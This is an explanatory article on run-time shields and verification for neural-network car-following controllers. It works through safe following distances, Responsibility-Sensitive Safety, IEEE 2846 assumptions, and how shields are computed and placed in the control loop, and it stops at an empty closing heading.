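# Run-time shields for neural network driving controllers, and how verification results shape them

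## Learned driving controllers and the check between network and car

A learned driving controller is a trained neural network that maps what a car observes to a driving action, such as braking or turning the wheel. Instead of writing rules by hand, engineers adjust the network's parameters until it drives well on recorded examples or in a simulator. No one can check the resulting function by reading it. The two main ways to guard against its mistakes are verification and shielding. Verification is offline mathematical analysis of the network over every input in a given set, whereas a test covers only a sample. A shield runs while the car drives, letting safe actions through and blocking or replacing unsafe ones.

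In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues combined shielding with verification, which they used to find the parts of a network's input space that need a shield. Their idea raises the broader question of how a shield designer can use knowledge of where a network misbehaves.

Most of the evidence comes from small robots and simulators. The 2024 experiments used an agent in a simple two-dimensional world and a robot navigating an unknown arena. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, used three simulated robot tasks and then moved one of the trained controllers to a physical indoor robot. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) combines a list of unsafe regions with a shield and tests the combination on four control benchmarks and an obstacle-avoidance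 task modelled on RoboRacer, a small research car. Commercial cars operate on a much larger scale, as the title of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) indicates. A good result on a small robot is evidence that a method works in principle, but rather weak evidence that it would work on a motorway.

### The control loop

Picture an ego car, the car under the controller's command, on a single lane behind a lead car. The ego car can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. It cannot steer around the lead car, and neither car reverses. Researchers have used variants of this situation for years. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, required the rear car to keep more than a given safe distance and, within that limit, to stay as close to the front car as possible. The demand for closeness matters, because without it a controller could satisfy the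 safety requirement by stopping and never moving again. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, put a neural network in charge of the rear car. Reduced to two cars, the loop in their version runs like this:

1. Sensors measure the positions and speeds of both cars.
2. Software turns the measurements into the network's input, a short list of numbers.
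3. The network computes one score for each of the three actions, and the action with the highest score wins. In a tie, the slower option wins.
4. The brakes or the engine carry out the action.
5. The cars move, and after at most T seconds the loop starts again.

The state is the actual physical situation, and the input is what the network receives about it. The two can differ. For example, if a sensor reports 60 metres to the lead car when the true distance is 40, the network may respond in a way that would be proper at 60 metres.

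The interval T between controller runs also matters. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, treat controllers that run at fixed intervals and hold the chosen action constant in between. Prebet and colleagues assume only that the gap between two runs never exceeds T, so their controller may run irregularly. Either way, the ego car cannot react between runs. If the network chooses to accelerate and the lead car brakes a moment later, the ego car keeps accelerating towards it for up to T seconds. The next run may also come too late because, as Kresse and colleagues point out, a car closing on an obstacle may already be going too fast to brake in time. A crash can therefore result from an action chosen many cycles earlier.

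Real driving networks work in the same loop, but with far larger inputs and richer outputs. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), the network receives camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command, and returns a trajectory, which is a series of future positions and headings. A simpler controller converts the trajectory into control commands, and the car executes only the first of them before the network plans again. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1, whose inputs include the car's last 16 positions, sampled ten times a second. The model outputs a sequence of steering and acceleration values. The example with three actions on one lane is drastically simpler, so that readers can follow the arithmetic by hand.

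### How a network comes to drive

Engineers usually train driving networks by imitation. They record human drivers, pair each situation with the driver's action, and adjust the network until its output is close to that action. Rowe and colleagues describe copying human driving logs as still the dominant training method for networks that go directly from sensor data to a driving plan.

Training a network to imitate recorded drivers reduces its error in the situations those drivers encountered, but on the road the network's own errors determine which situations come next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a report on experiments in the CARLA driving simulator, makes this mismatch central to its design. Suppose the recorded drivers always kept a generous distance from the car ahead. A network that drives very slightly too fast will shorten that distance a little in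 every cycle. After a while its inputs no longer resemble anything in the recordings, training has done nothing to make its output sensible there, and the errors grow. This is called covariate shift, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of input data between training and live use. Rowe and colleagues regard the problem as intrinsic to copying from logs, so that more recordings alone will not remove it.

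Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with trial and error. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic cycle: the learning controller, or agent, chooses an action, and its environment returns a new observation and a reward. For a car the reward might be positive for progress and sharply negative for a collision. Over many rounds the training changes the network so as to increase the expected sum of rewards,

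E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over everything that may happen. Trial and error with real cars would mean real crashes, so the trials take place in simulation. The simulator that Rowe and colleagues built handles about 50,000 steps a second on a single graphics processor, with every simulated car under the control of the network in training.

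Recent systems combine the two methods. Rowe and colleagues first train a small teacher network by reinforcement learning on a simplified description of the traffic. A larger network that works from images then learns to copy the teacher in situations its own driving creates, so that the teacher can correct its drift. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) takes a similar approach, turning real driving logs into interactive simulations for the teacher without using human trajectories as examples to copy. This approach partly addresses covariate shift, but it cannot help with events that the simulator rarely produces.

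### Good averages and rare inputs

The formula above is an average, so it can be high even when the controller fails badly in a rare case. In an invented example, a normal trip earns 20 points, a collision loses 1,000, and one arrangement of cars, which occurs once in a million trips, always ends in a collision. That arrangement lowers the average by about a thousandth of a point. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the controller to correct the behaviour, even if the arrangement comes up during training, which it may not.

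The car-following network of Prebet and colleagues had a similar problem. The other cars in its simulator followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of equations from traffic congestion research in which the car in front seldom brakes hard. The network drove without fault in that simulator. The researchers then tested it under two conditions that the specification allowed but training had neglected. The lead car made an emergency stop, and the ego car had the weakest brakes allowed, whereas training had assumed full braking power. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a situation where timely braking would have prevented the crash. Because the test changed both conditions at once, the figure does not isolate the effect of hard braking being rare in training.

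Tests without collisions do not prove that a controller is safe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 agents for each of their two tasks and picked the best five. In the two-dimensional world, those five reached their targets in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and none of them collided with anything in 100 random trials. For each of the five, a verifier still found inputs on which the agent acts unsafely. At the usual 95 percent confidence, 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of just under 3 percent. A separate measurement of the same agents without a shield recorded collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent.

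Stricter requirements need more trials. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 trials at the same confidence, an engineer needs about 300,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Corsi, Kim and Fox call the necessary amount of testing infeasible for systems that must be this reliable, and add that failures may still appear outside the test conditions. Verification is also limited, because one bad input among infinitely many proves that the network can fail but doesn't show how often, if ever, a car will encounter that input.

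### Analysis before the drive, checks during it

Verification starts from a safety property, a precise statement that something bad never happens. For the ego car, it might be that the network never chooses to accelerate when only braking is safe. The verifier either proves that the property holds for every input in the set under study or returns a counterexample, an input for which it fails. This happens before deployment, so it can be slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues report times of between one and a half and two and a quarter hours for each agent in the two-dimensional world. A shield, however, must judge the proposed action within the control cycle and have another ready in case it rejects that one.

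When a network fails verification, the engineers have a proof that their controller is unsafe but still have no safe controller. A shield supplies a safe alternative action, but it requires computation at every step, and its guarantee depends on a model of the world. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield cannot protect against a safety-relevant factor that its model leaves out. For example, a shield for the ego car that assumes moderate braking by the lead car will allow following distances that are too short when the lead car makes an emergency stop. A shield also guarantees only that its replacement action is safe, so the action may be a poor one for the journey.

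Some shields need much more computation than others. Corsi, Amir and colleagues built 1,000 logical formulas into each of their shields, and they note that this number affects the overhead. The shield multiplied computing time by 31 to 40 in the two-dimensional world and by less than 5 in the robot-navigation task. In the two-dimensional world it replaced only 5 to 11 percent of the actions, so most of the computation went into confirming actions that were already safe. A shield for two cars on one lane can consist of a few lines of arithmetic, so switching it off would save little computation.

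Size is the harder limit for verification. Corsi, Kim and Fox verify only a small final part of their robot controller, two layers of 32 units with a few thousand parameters. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its Alpamayo driving model, compares versions with half a billion and three billion parameters. No current verifier can handle networks close to that size, which is why Corsi, Kim and Fox split their controller.

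Engineers can also repair the network. Retraining is the simplest option, but it changes behaviour everywhere and may introduce new failures. For this reason, Kresse and colleagues change the controller's action only in selected parts of its state space. To do that, they need verification to show where the controller can fail, as well as whether it can.

Some verification methods compute whole regions of inputs on which a network chooses unsafe actions, rather than a single counterexample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists three uses for such regions: directing further training to them, building shields or recovery manoeuvres around them, and estimating how much risk remains. Corsi, Kim and Fox want inputs divided before deployment into those the network already handles safely and those that call for intervention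 at run time.

For the ego car, a map of this kind would show the combinations of distance and speeds at which the network keeps the car's speed constant or accelerates although only braking is safe. Drawing it requires information that is not in the network's parameters, because whether 30 metres is enough depends on how fast both cars are going, how hard each can brake and how long the ego car may take to react.

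## Unsafe states, dangerous states and unsafe actions

Suppose the ego car drives 30 metres behind the lead car, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). They have not collided, and they will not as long as the lead car keeps its speed. But if the lead car brakes as hard as it can and the ego car has weaker brakes, the ego car may hit it even if both start braking at the same instant. In everyday language, the crash, the situation before it and the decision to follow so closely are all "unsafe", but a shield designer has to distinguish between them.

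An unsafe state is one in which the safety property no longer holds. For two cars on one lane, this means a collision. In a dangerous state, the cars have not yet collided, but no action of the ego car can guarantee that they won't. A safe set contains no collisions, and from each of its states some action is certain to keep the car inside the set. An unsafe action is one that could take the car out of the safe set.

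"Certain" here means certain whatever the lead car does, within stated limits. The ego car has to act before it knows what the other driver will do, so *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes the problem as a game between the controller and a disturbance. The largest safe set contains all starting states from which the controller can win against every disturbance. The guarantee has no time limit, because each safe action leaves the car in the set, where another safe action is available.

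A safe set can be small. For example, all states in which the ego car stands still, clear of the lead car, form a safe set, because the ego car can stay parked and the lead car never reverses. But a shield built on that set would forbid driving. A shield built on anything smaller than the largest safe set is less permissive, because it also blocks safe actions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore recommends making the safe set as large as possible. The dangerous states are the collision-free states outside the largest safe set.

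Dangerous states exist because cars cannot stop instantly. *The region of inevitable collision* notes that for a vehicle without momentum, the only states that lead inevitably to a collision are the collisions themselves. For a car, the region of such states grows with the square of the speed. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s and 90 metres from 30 m/s. A check that tested only whether the next step ends in a crash would approve every step up to the point where braking no longer helps. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes states that are acceptable now, but from which a later failure is unavoidable, as typical in robot navigation.

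A dangerous state need not end in a crash. *Inevitable collision states* defines a stricter notion, a state from which a collision follows whatever the robot does. The ego car 30 metres behind the lead car is not in such a state, since the lead car may drive on, but its safety now depends on what the other driver does.

### The safe following distance

For a model with finitely many states, a computer can find the largest safe set by working backwards from the collisions. For two cars on one lane, the physics of braking gives the answer directly. The derivation here follows the highway model of Prebet and colleagues, who treat each car as a point and count a collision when the points are less than one car length apart. The example uses these values:

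- Both cars drive at 30 m/s and are 5 m long.
- The ego car can always brake at 5 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.
- The controller runs once a second, and "accelerate" means 3 m/s².

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). The ego car needs up to 900/10 = 90 metres. In the worst case the lead car brakes at full force immediately and stops after 900/16 = 56.25 metres. The ego car must come to rest at least one car length behind it, so the distance between the centres must exceed

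5 + 90 − 56.25 = 38.75 metres.

In general, with d for the centre-to-centre distance, L for the car length, v_e and v_o for the speeds of the ego car and the other car, b for the ego car's guaranteed braking and B for the other car's strongest braking, the condition is

d > L + v_e²/(2b) − v_o²/(2B).

The cars must also be clear of each other at the start, which matters when the lead car is much faster and the right-hand side becomes small or negative. The safe set for the example consists of the states that meet both requirements when the controller runs. Prebet and colleagues start their safety proof from the same condition, because no controller could guarantee safety outside it.

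Comparing the cars' final positions is enough to rule out a collision on the way, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car, which brakes harder, is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end. This argument requires the ego car's guaranteed braking to be weaker than the lead car's assumed maximum, as it is here.

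The figure of 38.75 metres applies if the ego car brakes now. If it does something else for one cycle, it covers more ground before braking and may also start braking from a higher speed. For an acceleration a held for T seconds, the extra distance is

(v_e T + aT²/2) × (1 + a/b).

The left-hand factor is the distance driven during the cycle. Multiplying it by a/b gives the change in braking distance caused by the change in speed. If the car keeps its speed, a is 0 and the extra distance is 30 metres. If it accelerates, the extra distance is 31.5 × 1.6 = 50.4 metres.

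| Action | Driven before full braking | Speed when full braking starts | Braking distance | Centre-to-centre distance must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 0 m | 30 m/s | 90 m | 38.75 m |
| Keep speed | 30 m | 30 m/s | 90 m | 68.75 m |
| Accelerate | 31.5 m | 33 m/s | 108.9 m | 89.15 m |

Between 5 and 38.75 metres, the state is dangerous. Between 38.75 and 68.75 metres, only braking is safe. Beyond 68.75 metres, keeping speed is also safe, and beyond 89.15 metres all three actions are. A controller with finer control can also brake gently, for example at 2 m/s² for one cycle, which is safe beyond 56.15 metres. If the car will stop before the cycle ends, Prebet and colleagues adjust the formula to use its actual stopping point. They also count any braking harder than the guaranteed 5 m/s² as 5 m/s², because the car might not be able to sustain it.

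Now suppose the ego car is 60 metres behind the lead car, and its network chooses to keep speed just as the lead car starts to brake at 8 m/s². One second later the cars are still 56 metres apart, so a check for collisions during the step finds none. But the lead car has slowed to 22 m/s, and the ego car now needs a gap of more than 64.75 metres to avoid a collision by braking. It brakes at 5 m/s² from then on and still hits the lead car about four seconds later, at roughly 9 m/s. If it had braked from the start, it would have stopped with 21 metres between the bumpers. Keeping speed was therefore the unsafe action, even though the cars would not have collided if the lead car had not braked.

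Distance and speed do not fully describe the state between two runs of the controller. An ego car that has just begun a one-second cycle of constant speed at a distance of 50 metres cannot brake until the cycle ends, so meeting the 38.75-metre condition is not enough to keep it safe. Prebet and colleagues therefore include the time since the last run in the condition they prove is maintained.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

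The best-known formula for a safe following distance comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. It does not promise that a car will never be in an accident, but it sets out how a car must drive so as not to cause one. For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f, the minimum distance between the bumpers is

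d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + a_acc ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}.

Here ρ is the response time, a_acc is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_min is the minimum braking it is guaranteed to apply afterwards, and b_max is the front car's maximum braking. With the example's numbers and the one-second cycle as the response time, the distance is 30 + 1.5 + 108.9 − 56.25 = 84.15 metres.

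Adding one car length gives 89.15 metres, the threshold for accelerating. The match is exact because both calculations assume that the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² for one second and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start. The 5-metre difference comes from how the distance is measured, with half a car length counted at each end. Mixing up the two conventions would make the ego car's safety margin 5 metres too small or too large.

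RSS assumes the worst behaviour during the response time, whatever the car intends to do. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, uses RSS in this way. Its basic rule makes the ego car slow down whenever the gap is no larger than the RSS distance, even if the network proposed only to keep speed. In the example, that rule would make the car brake at 75 metres between centres, while the table permits keeping speed. For a car already at its top speed, the paper sets the acceleration in the formula to zero. With the example's figures, this gives 63.75 metres between bumpers, which is the threshold for keeping speed minus the car length.

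In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use "dangerous" differently, for every distance below d_min. A car that has just dropped below that distance may still accelerate for its full response time before it has to brake. In the example, a car 80 metres behind the lead car is "dangerous" by their definition but well inside the safe set.

### Cut-ins, cars from behind and sudden stops

The example of two cars in one lane is simple partly because no other car can enter the lane. When the ego car follows at 100 metres, every action is safe. If a third car then changes lanes and ends up 35 metres ahead at 30 m/s, the ego car is suddenly in a dangerous state, even though its controller took no unsafe action. If the model allowed cars to appear at any distance, hardly any state with the ego car in motion would be safe. The single-lane model forbids lane changes, so its guarantee does not cover this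 event.

When another car cuts in, whether the ego car stays in the safe set depends on the other car's speed as well as its distance. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 35 m/s, the ego car stays in the safe set, because the other car's longer stopping distance lowers the threshold to 18.4 metres. At 20 m/s the threshold is 70 metres, so a car that cuts in 60 metres ahead puts the ego car outside the safe set.

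RSS handles a cut-in by assigning responsibility. It adds a safe sideways distance and treats a situation as dangerous only when both the sideways and lengthwise distances are too small. The duty to respond depends on which distance became too small last. If the sideways distance did, the car cutting in must stop its sideways movement. If it does not, the ego car must still evade if it can do so without causing another accident.

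A rule that only blocks unsafe actions cannot help the ego car choose, because from a dangerous state no action is guaranteed to prevent a crash. Braking is still the sensible choice. The lead car may brake less hard than it could, the ego car's brakes may be better than assumed, and even if the cars collide, braking usually lowers the impact speed. *ScenePilot* (2026) distinguishes the cautious RSS distance from the distance physically needed to avoid a crash if both cars brake at their limits. If the ego car in the example could also brake at 8 m/s² and did so at the same moment as the lead car, it would avoid the crash from any starting gap, provided both cars started at the same speed.

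Prebet and colleagues treat a car closing from behind separately, as a case with one other car, and let the ego car escape by accelerating. Suppose the top speed is 40 m/s, the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s and can always accelerate at 3 m/s², and the rear car is already at top speed. The rear car gains 16.7 metres while the ego car speeds up, so their centres must start more than 21.7 metres apart. But if there is also a car just ahead, accelerating may make the ego car hit it.

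Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car surrounded by traffic and conclude that no action can make it absolutely safe. They write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They instead make the rear car responsible for keeping a distance and do not require the front car to speed up. A car can then calculate a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obey the strictest. The resulting safety property is weaker, because the ego car can guarantee that it will not hit the car ahead but not that no one will hit it.

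The guarantee fails if the lead car stops faster than assumed. In the example, a gap of 40 metres puts the ego car just inside the safe set. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 45 metres, and the ego car, braking at 5 m/s² from the same moment, hits it at 10 m/s. If the lead car runs into an obstacle and stops almost on the spot, the ego car needs 95 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately.

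If we assume the worst case, that the front car can brake without limit, the last term of the RSS formula disappears, and the required gap in the example grows from 84.15 to 140.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because the ego car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set reasonable values instead.

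### Who decides what to assume

The thresholds are quite sensitive to the values chosen. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a driver model from UN Regulation 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping. The model assumes that the other car brakes at 7 m/s² at most. German rules allow developers to assume a maximum of 10 m/s² for vehicles in front. With the other figures of the example unchanged, the threshold for braking now is 30.7 metres under the UN value and 50 metres under the German one. At 40 metres, the car is therefore safe under the UN value but in danger under the German one.

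The threshold for braking also depends on assumptions about the ego car. *VLM-CASE* (2026) assumes that the ego car brakes less hard on slippery roads. If its assumed braking falls from 5 to 4 m/s² while the lead car's stays at 8, its stopping distance grows by 22.5 metres and the threshold rises to 61.25 metres. The highway model also ignores the time brakes take to build up force. The UN driver model limits how quickly braking can increase, and applying its limit to the ego car would add about 6 metres. A manufacturer can at least measure its own car's brakes, but it has to guess how hard the car ahead can brake.

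The main attempt to agree on such guesses is IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE (2022) published in April of that year. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider when they build safety models for automated driving. The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defined in an overview of the draft as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. Like RSS, the standard therefore does not assume the theoretical worst case by default.

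For a car following another, the list contains only the assumption that the lead car's braking does not exceed some maximum. For a car with traffic both ahead and behind, it adds three assumptions about the car behind, which are limits on its acceleration and response time and a minimum for its braking. The RSS formula uses the same kinds of quantity. The car-following scenario also requires that the ego car can still avoid a frontal collision without an emergency manoeuvre, so it excludes cars already in a dangerous state.

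The overview gives the maximum braking as a symbol without a value. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. Researchers can take values from recorded traffic, as Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) did in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*. But emergency stops are rare, so the hardest braking in a recording may be well below the hardest that occurs on the road. IEEE (2025) has since issued IEEE 3321, a guide to choosing values for a given situation and updating them as the situation develops. An amendment followed in May 2026, and IEEE (2026) describes it as covering more scenarios and road users. The additions include lane changes, so they address the cut-in problem.

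A car built to the standard can still crash. IEEE's working group excludes perception errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, add that it does not prescribe how the ego car should behave or how to test for conformity, and that conforming cars may be unsafe with one another. They show why testing each car against a common reference car would not be enough for a chain of cars in one lane.

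An example with invented numbers shows the effect. All cars drive at 30 m/s with 32 metres between bumpers. The reference car brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.4-second delay. Car A brakes at 6 m/s² and car B at 5 m/s², each after a one-second delay. Either car can safely follow the reference car or be followed by it. But if B follows A and A makes an emergency stop, B needs 120 metres to stop and has 107.

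## What a shield is and how it is computed

A shield must prevent the car from ever violating the safety property, whatever the learned controller proposes, and must interfere only when a violation would otherwise be possible. It could meet the first requirement alone by keeping the car parked, or the second alone by letting every action through. In the running example, with both cars at 30 m/s and 60 metres apart, a shield that meets both requirements must reject "keep speed" and "accelerate" but let "brake" through. At 100 metres, it must let all three through.

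The two requirements come from hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wrote *Shield Synthesis* to protect circuits that are too complex to verify. In one of their examples, a traffic light controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road may use many sensors and elaborate rules to keep traffic flowing, but three properties must always hold: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a phase of red for both. A circuit that always showed red on both roads would satisfy all three properties, but no traffic could cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore required the shield to change the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible.

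Their program built a shield for the crossing from the three properties alone, in a fraction of a second. It did not need the controller's design, so the same shield works with any controller, which makes the idea attractive for neural networks. Some earlier methods of run-time enforcement halted a program when it broke a rule, or held its actions back until they were known to be safe. Neither works for a circuit that must produce an output at every step, or for a car at 30 m/s. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea further back, to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one.

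*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning, where they protect the agent both during and after training. These shields also need a model of the surroundings, because a collision depends on what the car's actions lead to, whereas the traffic light properties concern the controller's own outputs. The model can be coarse as long as it includes everything that may really happen.

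One of their experiments used a very simple simulated car, which had to circle a block without hitting a wall. There was no other traffic, and the shield's only input was whether a wall was closer than 60 pixels, and on which side. Computing the shield took two seconds. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

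### Warnings, penalties and emergency braking

A monitor that only warns is one of several safeguards that resemble shields. It may measure the same distances and speeds as a shield, but it doesn't change the controller's action, so safety depends on whether someone responds in time.

Penalizing unsafe actions during training makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross slippery ground next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for slipping into the lava. The agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Larger penalties can also limit the reward an agent earns. In a grid-world task used by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent with large penalties and no shield never earned as much reward as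 the shielded agent.

Automatic emergency braking overrides the driver only when a collision is close. Suppose it brakes once the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) drops below two seconds. In the earlier example, the lead car brakes hard from 60 metres ahead, and after the ego car has kept its speed for one second, it can no longer avoid the crash by braking at 5 m/s². The gap between the bumpers is then 51 metres and closing at 8 m/s, so the time to collision is still 6.4 seconds and the system does not brake. A shield would have rejected "keep speed" a second earlier, before the lead car braked. Emergency braking can prevent many crashes and soften others, but it does not keep the car inside a safe set.

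### Before or after the choice

A shield can act at two points in the control loop. In pre-shielding, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe.

Suppose the ego car is 75 metres behind the lead car, and its network scores "accelerate" highest, "keep speed" second and "brake" lowest. At this distance, only accelerating is unsafe. A pre-shield removes "accelerate" from the list of available actions, so the network picks "keep speed". A post-shield receives "accelerate" and must replace it. If its fallback is always to brake, the car brakes even though keeping its speed would be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by having the agent pass on a ranking of its actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. Once training is finished and the network always picks the highest-scoring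 available action, a pre-shield and a post-shield that uses this ranking lead to the same action.

The choice matters more during training. Könighofer and colleagues point out that pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do, and with these the agent still selects the final action. Without such a version, pre-shielding can be difficult to integrate.

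Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm, and even with a network that has already been trained. But replacing actions during training may slow exploration, and it can make it unclear which action led to a reward. If the network proposes to accelerate at 60 metres and the shield brakes instead, the reward that follows results from braking. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning it to the action that the car carried out. For the rejected action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement. If it gets the same reward, the network never has to learn that accelerating was wrong, because the shield always corrects it. Even with the penalty, the trained network may still propose unsafe actions.

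A network that never crashed while training under a post-shield may therefore still be unsafe without it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay active after training. Könighofer and colleagues add that shields often speed up learning but can also slow it, because experience of unsafe states may help an agent learn its task.

### Working backwards from the collision

For a finite model, a standard procedure finds the safe actions by treating the surrounding traffic as an opponent that always makes the worst move for the ego car. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too cautious, because it gives improbable moves the same weight as likely ones, but the safety guarantee then holds for every move in the model.

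The procedure is easiest to follow on a small invented grid. Distances come in spaces of 5 metres and speeds in units of 5 m/s, from 0 to 30 m/s. Once a second the ego car chooses to brake by one unit, keep its speed or accelerate by one unit. The lead car may brake by up to two units, keep its speed or accelerate by one, and the ego car has to choose without knowing which. Then each car moves forward by its new speed. The lead car can thus brake at up to 10 m/s², rather than the 8 m/s² of the running example, so that all values are whole units. With gaps between the bumpers of 0 to 40 spaces and seven possible speeds for each car, the model has 41 × 7 × 7 = 2,009 states. The computation has four steps:

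1. Mark every state with a gap of zero as a collision.
2. Go through the unmarked states. Mark a state if, for every action of the ego car, the lead car has a move that leads to a state marked in an earlier pass.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.
4. In each remaining state, allow the actions after which no move of the lead car leads to a marked state.

Suppose two cars are both travelling at 15 m/s, or three units. If the gap between them is one space, the ego car's best action is to brake to two units. If the lead car brakes to one unit, the gap shrinks to zero, so the first pass marks this state. If the gap is two spaces, the same moves leave a gap of one space, with the ego car at two units and the lead car at one. The first pass also marks that state, because the lead car can then stop while the ego car still moves forward one space. The second pass therefore marks the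 state with a two-space gap. If the gap is three spaces, the ego car can always stop in time, so no pass marks that state.

At 30 m/s, the procedure marks a gap of nine spaces, or 45 metres, only in the fifth pass, because the collision is five seconds away. The sixth pass marks no new states. The marked states without a collision are the dangerous states, and the unmarked states form the model's largest safe set.

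For the two cars at 15 m/s, step 4 allows braking if the gap is at least 15 metres, keeping speed if it is at least 30 metres, and accelerating if it is at least 50 metres. The formula for the safe following distance, with the same rates of braking and acceleration, gives 11.25, 26.25 and 46.25 metres between the bumpers. The coarse grid therefore makes each threshold 3.75 metres too cautious. The grid also simplifies how cars move within a second, and the model for a real shield would have to cover that movement.

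Könighofer and colleagues note that the computation grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions. The shield can then look up the allowed actions in a table. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield meets both requirements. Every state it permits has at least one safe action. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action might lead to a violation whatever the agent does later. Whether interference is "necessary" therefore depends on the model. If the model allows the lead car to brake at 10 m/s² but no real car ahead exceeds 7 m/s², the shield will block actions that are safe on the road.

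The same procedure works for properties that involve time. Alshiekh and colleagues use it for a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds, so the model must also record how recently the valve changed. Up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out, so the level can rise by six litres before the valve may close again. The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

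A car may still end up in a dangerous state, for example because another car has cut in. The table contains no allowed action for such a state, so the designer must specify a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking, or the least risky action available.

### How much a shield should permit

The simplest shield for the ego car is Bombarda and colleagues' basic rule, which brakes whenever the gap is below the RSS distance. It meets the first requirement, but with both cars at 30 m/s it overrides "keep speed" at gaps between 68.75 and 89.15 metres, where keeping speed is safe. A more permissive shield compares the gap with a separate threshold for each action, and intervenes in that range only if the network outputs "accelerate".

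The two shields make the car drive differently. Suppose the ego car follows at 75 metres and 30 m/s, and the network proposes to keep that speed. The simple shield brakes at 5 m/s² instead. One second later, the ego car travels at 25 m/s and the RSS limit has fallen to 53.65 metres, so the shield no longer restricts the network. If the network then accelerates for two seconds to catch up, the car reaches 31 m/s at a distance of 81.5 metres. The limit is now 96.85 metres, so the shield brakes again. Passengers would feel repeated jolts, and the driver behind would see the car brake repeatedly for no apparent reason. The more permissive shield would have let the car stay at 75 metres and 30 m/s.

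The simple shield also leaves more room between cars. At 30 m/s, its limit is a time gap of about 2.8 seconds between bumpers, compared with 2.1 seconds at the threshold for keeping speed. It is easier to check because it needs only one comparison and one fallback action. A designer might accept some unnecessary braking in exchange, but frequent braking without visible cause may put the car at risk of being hit from behind, which the single-lane model leaves out.

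### When some risk is acceptable

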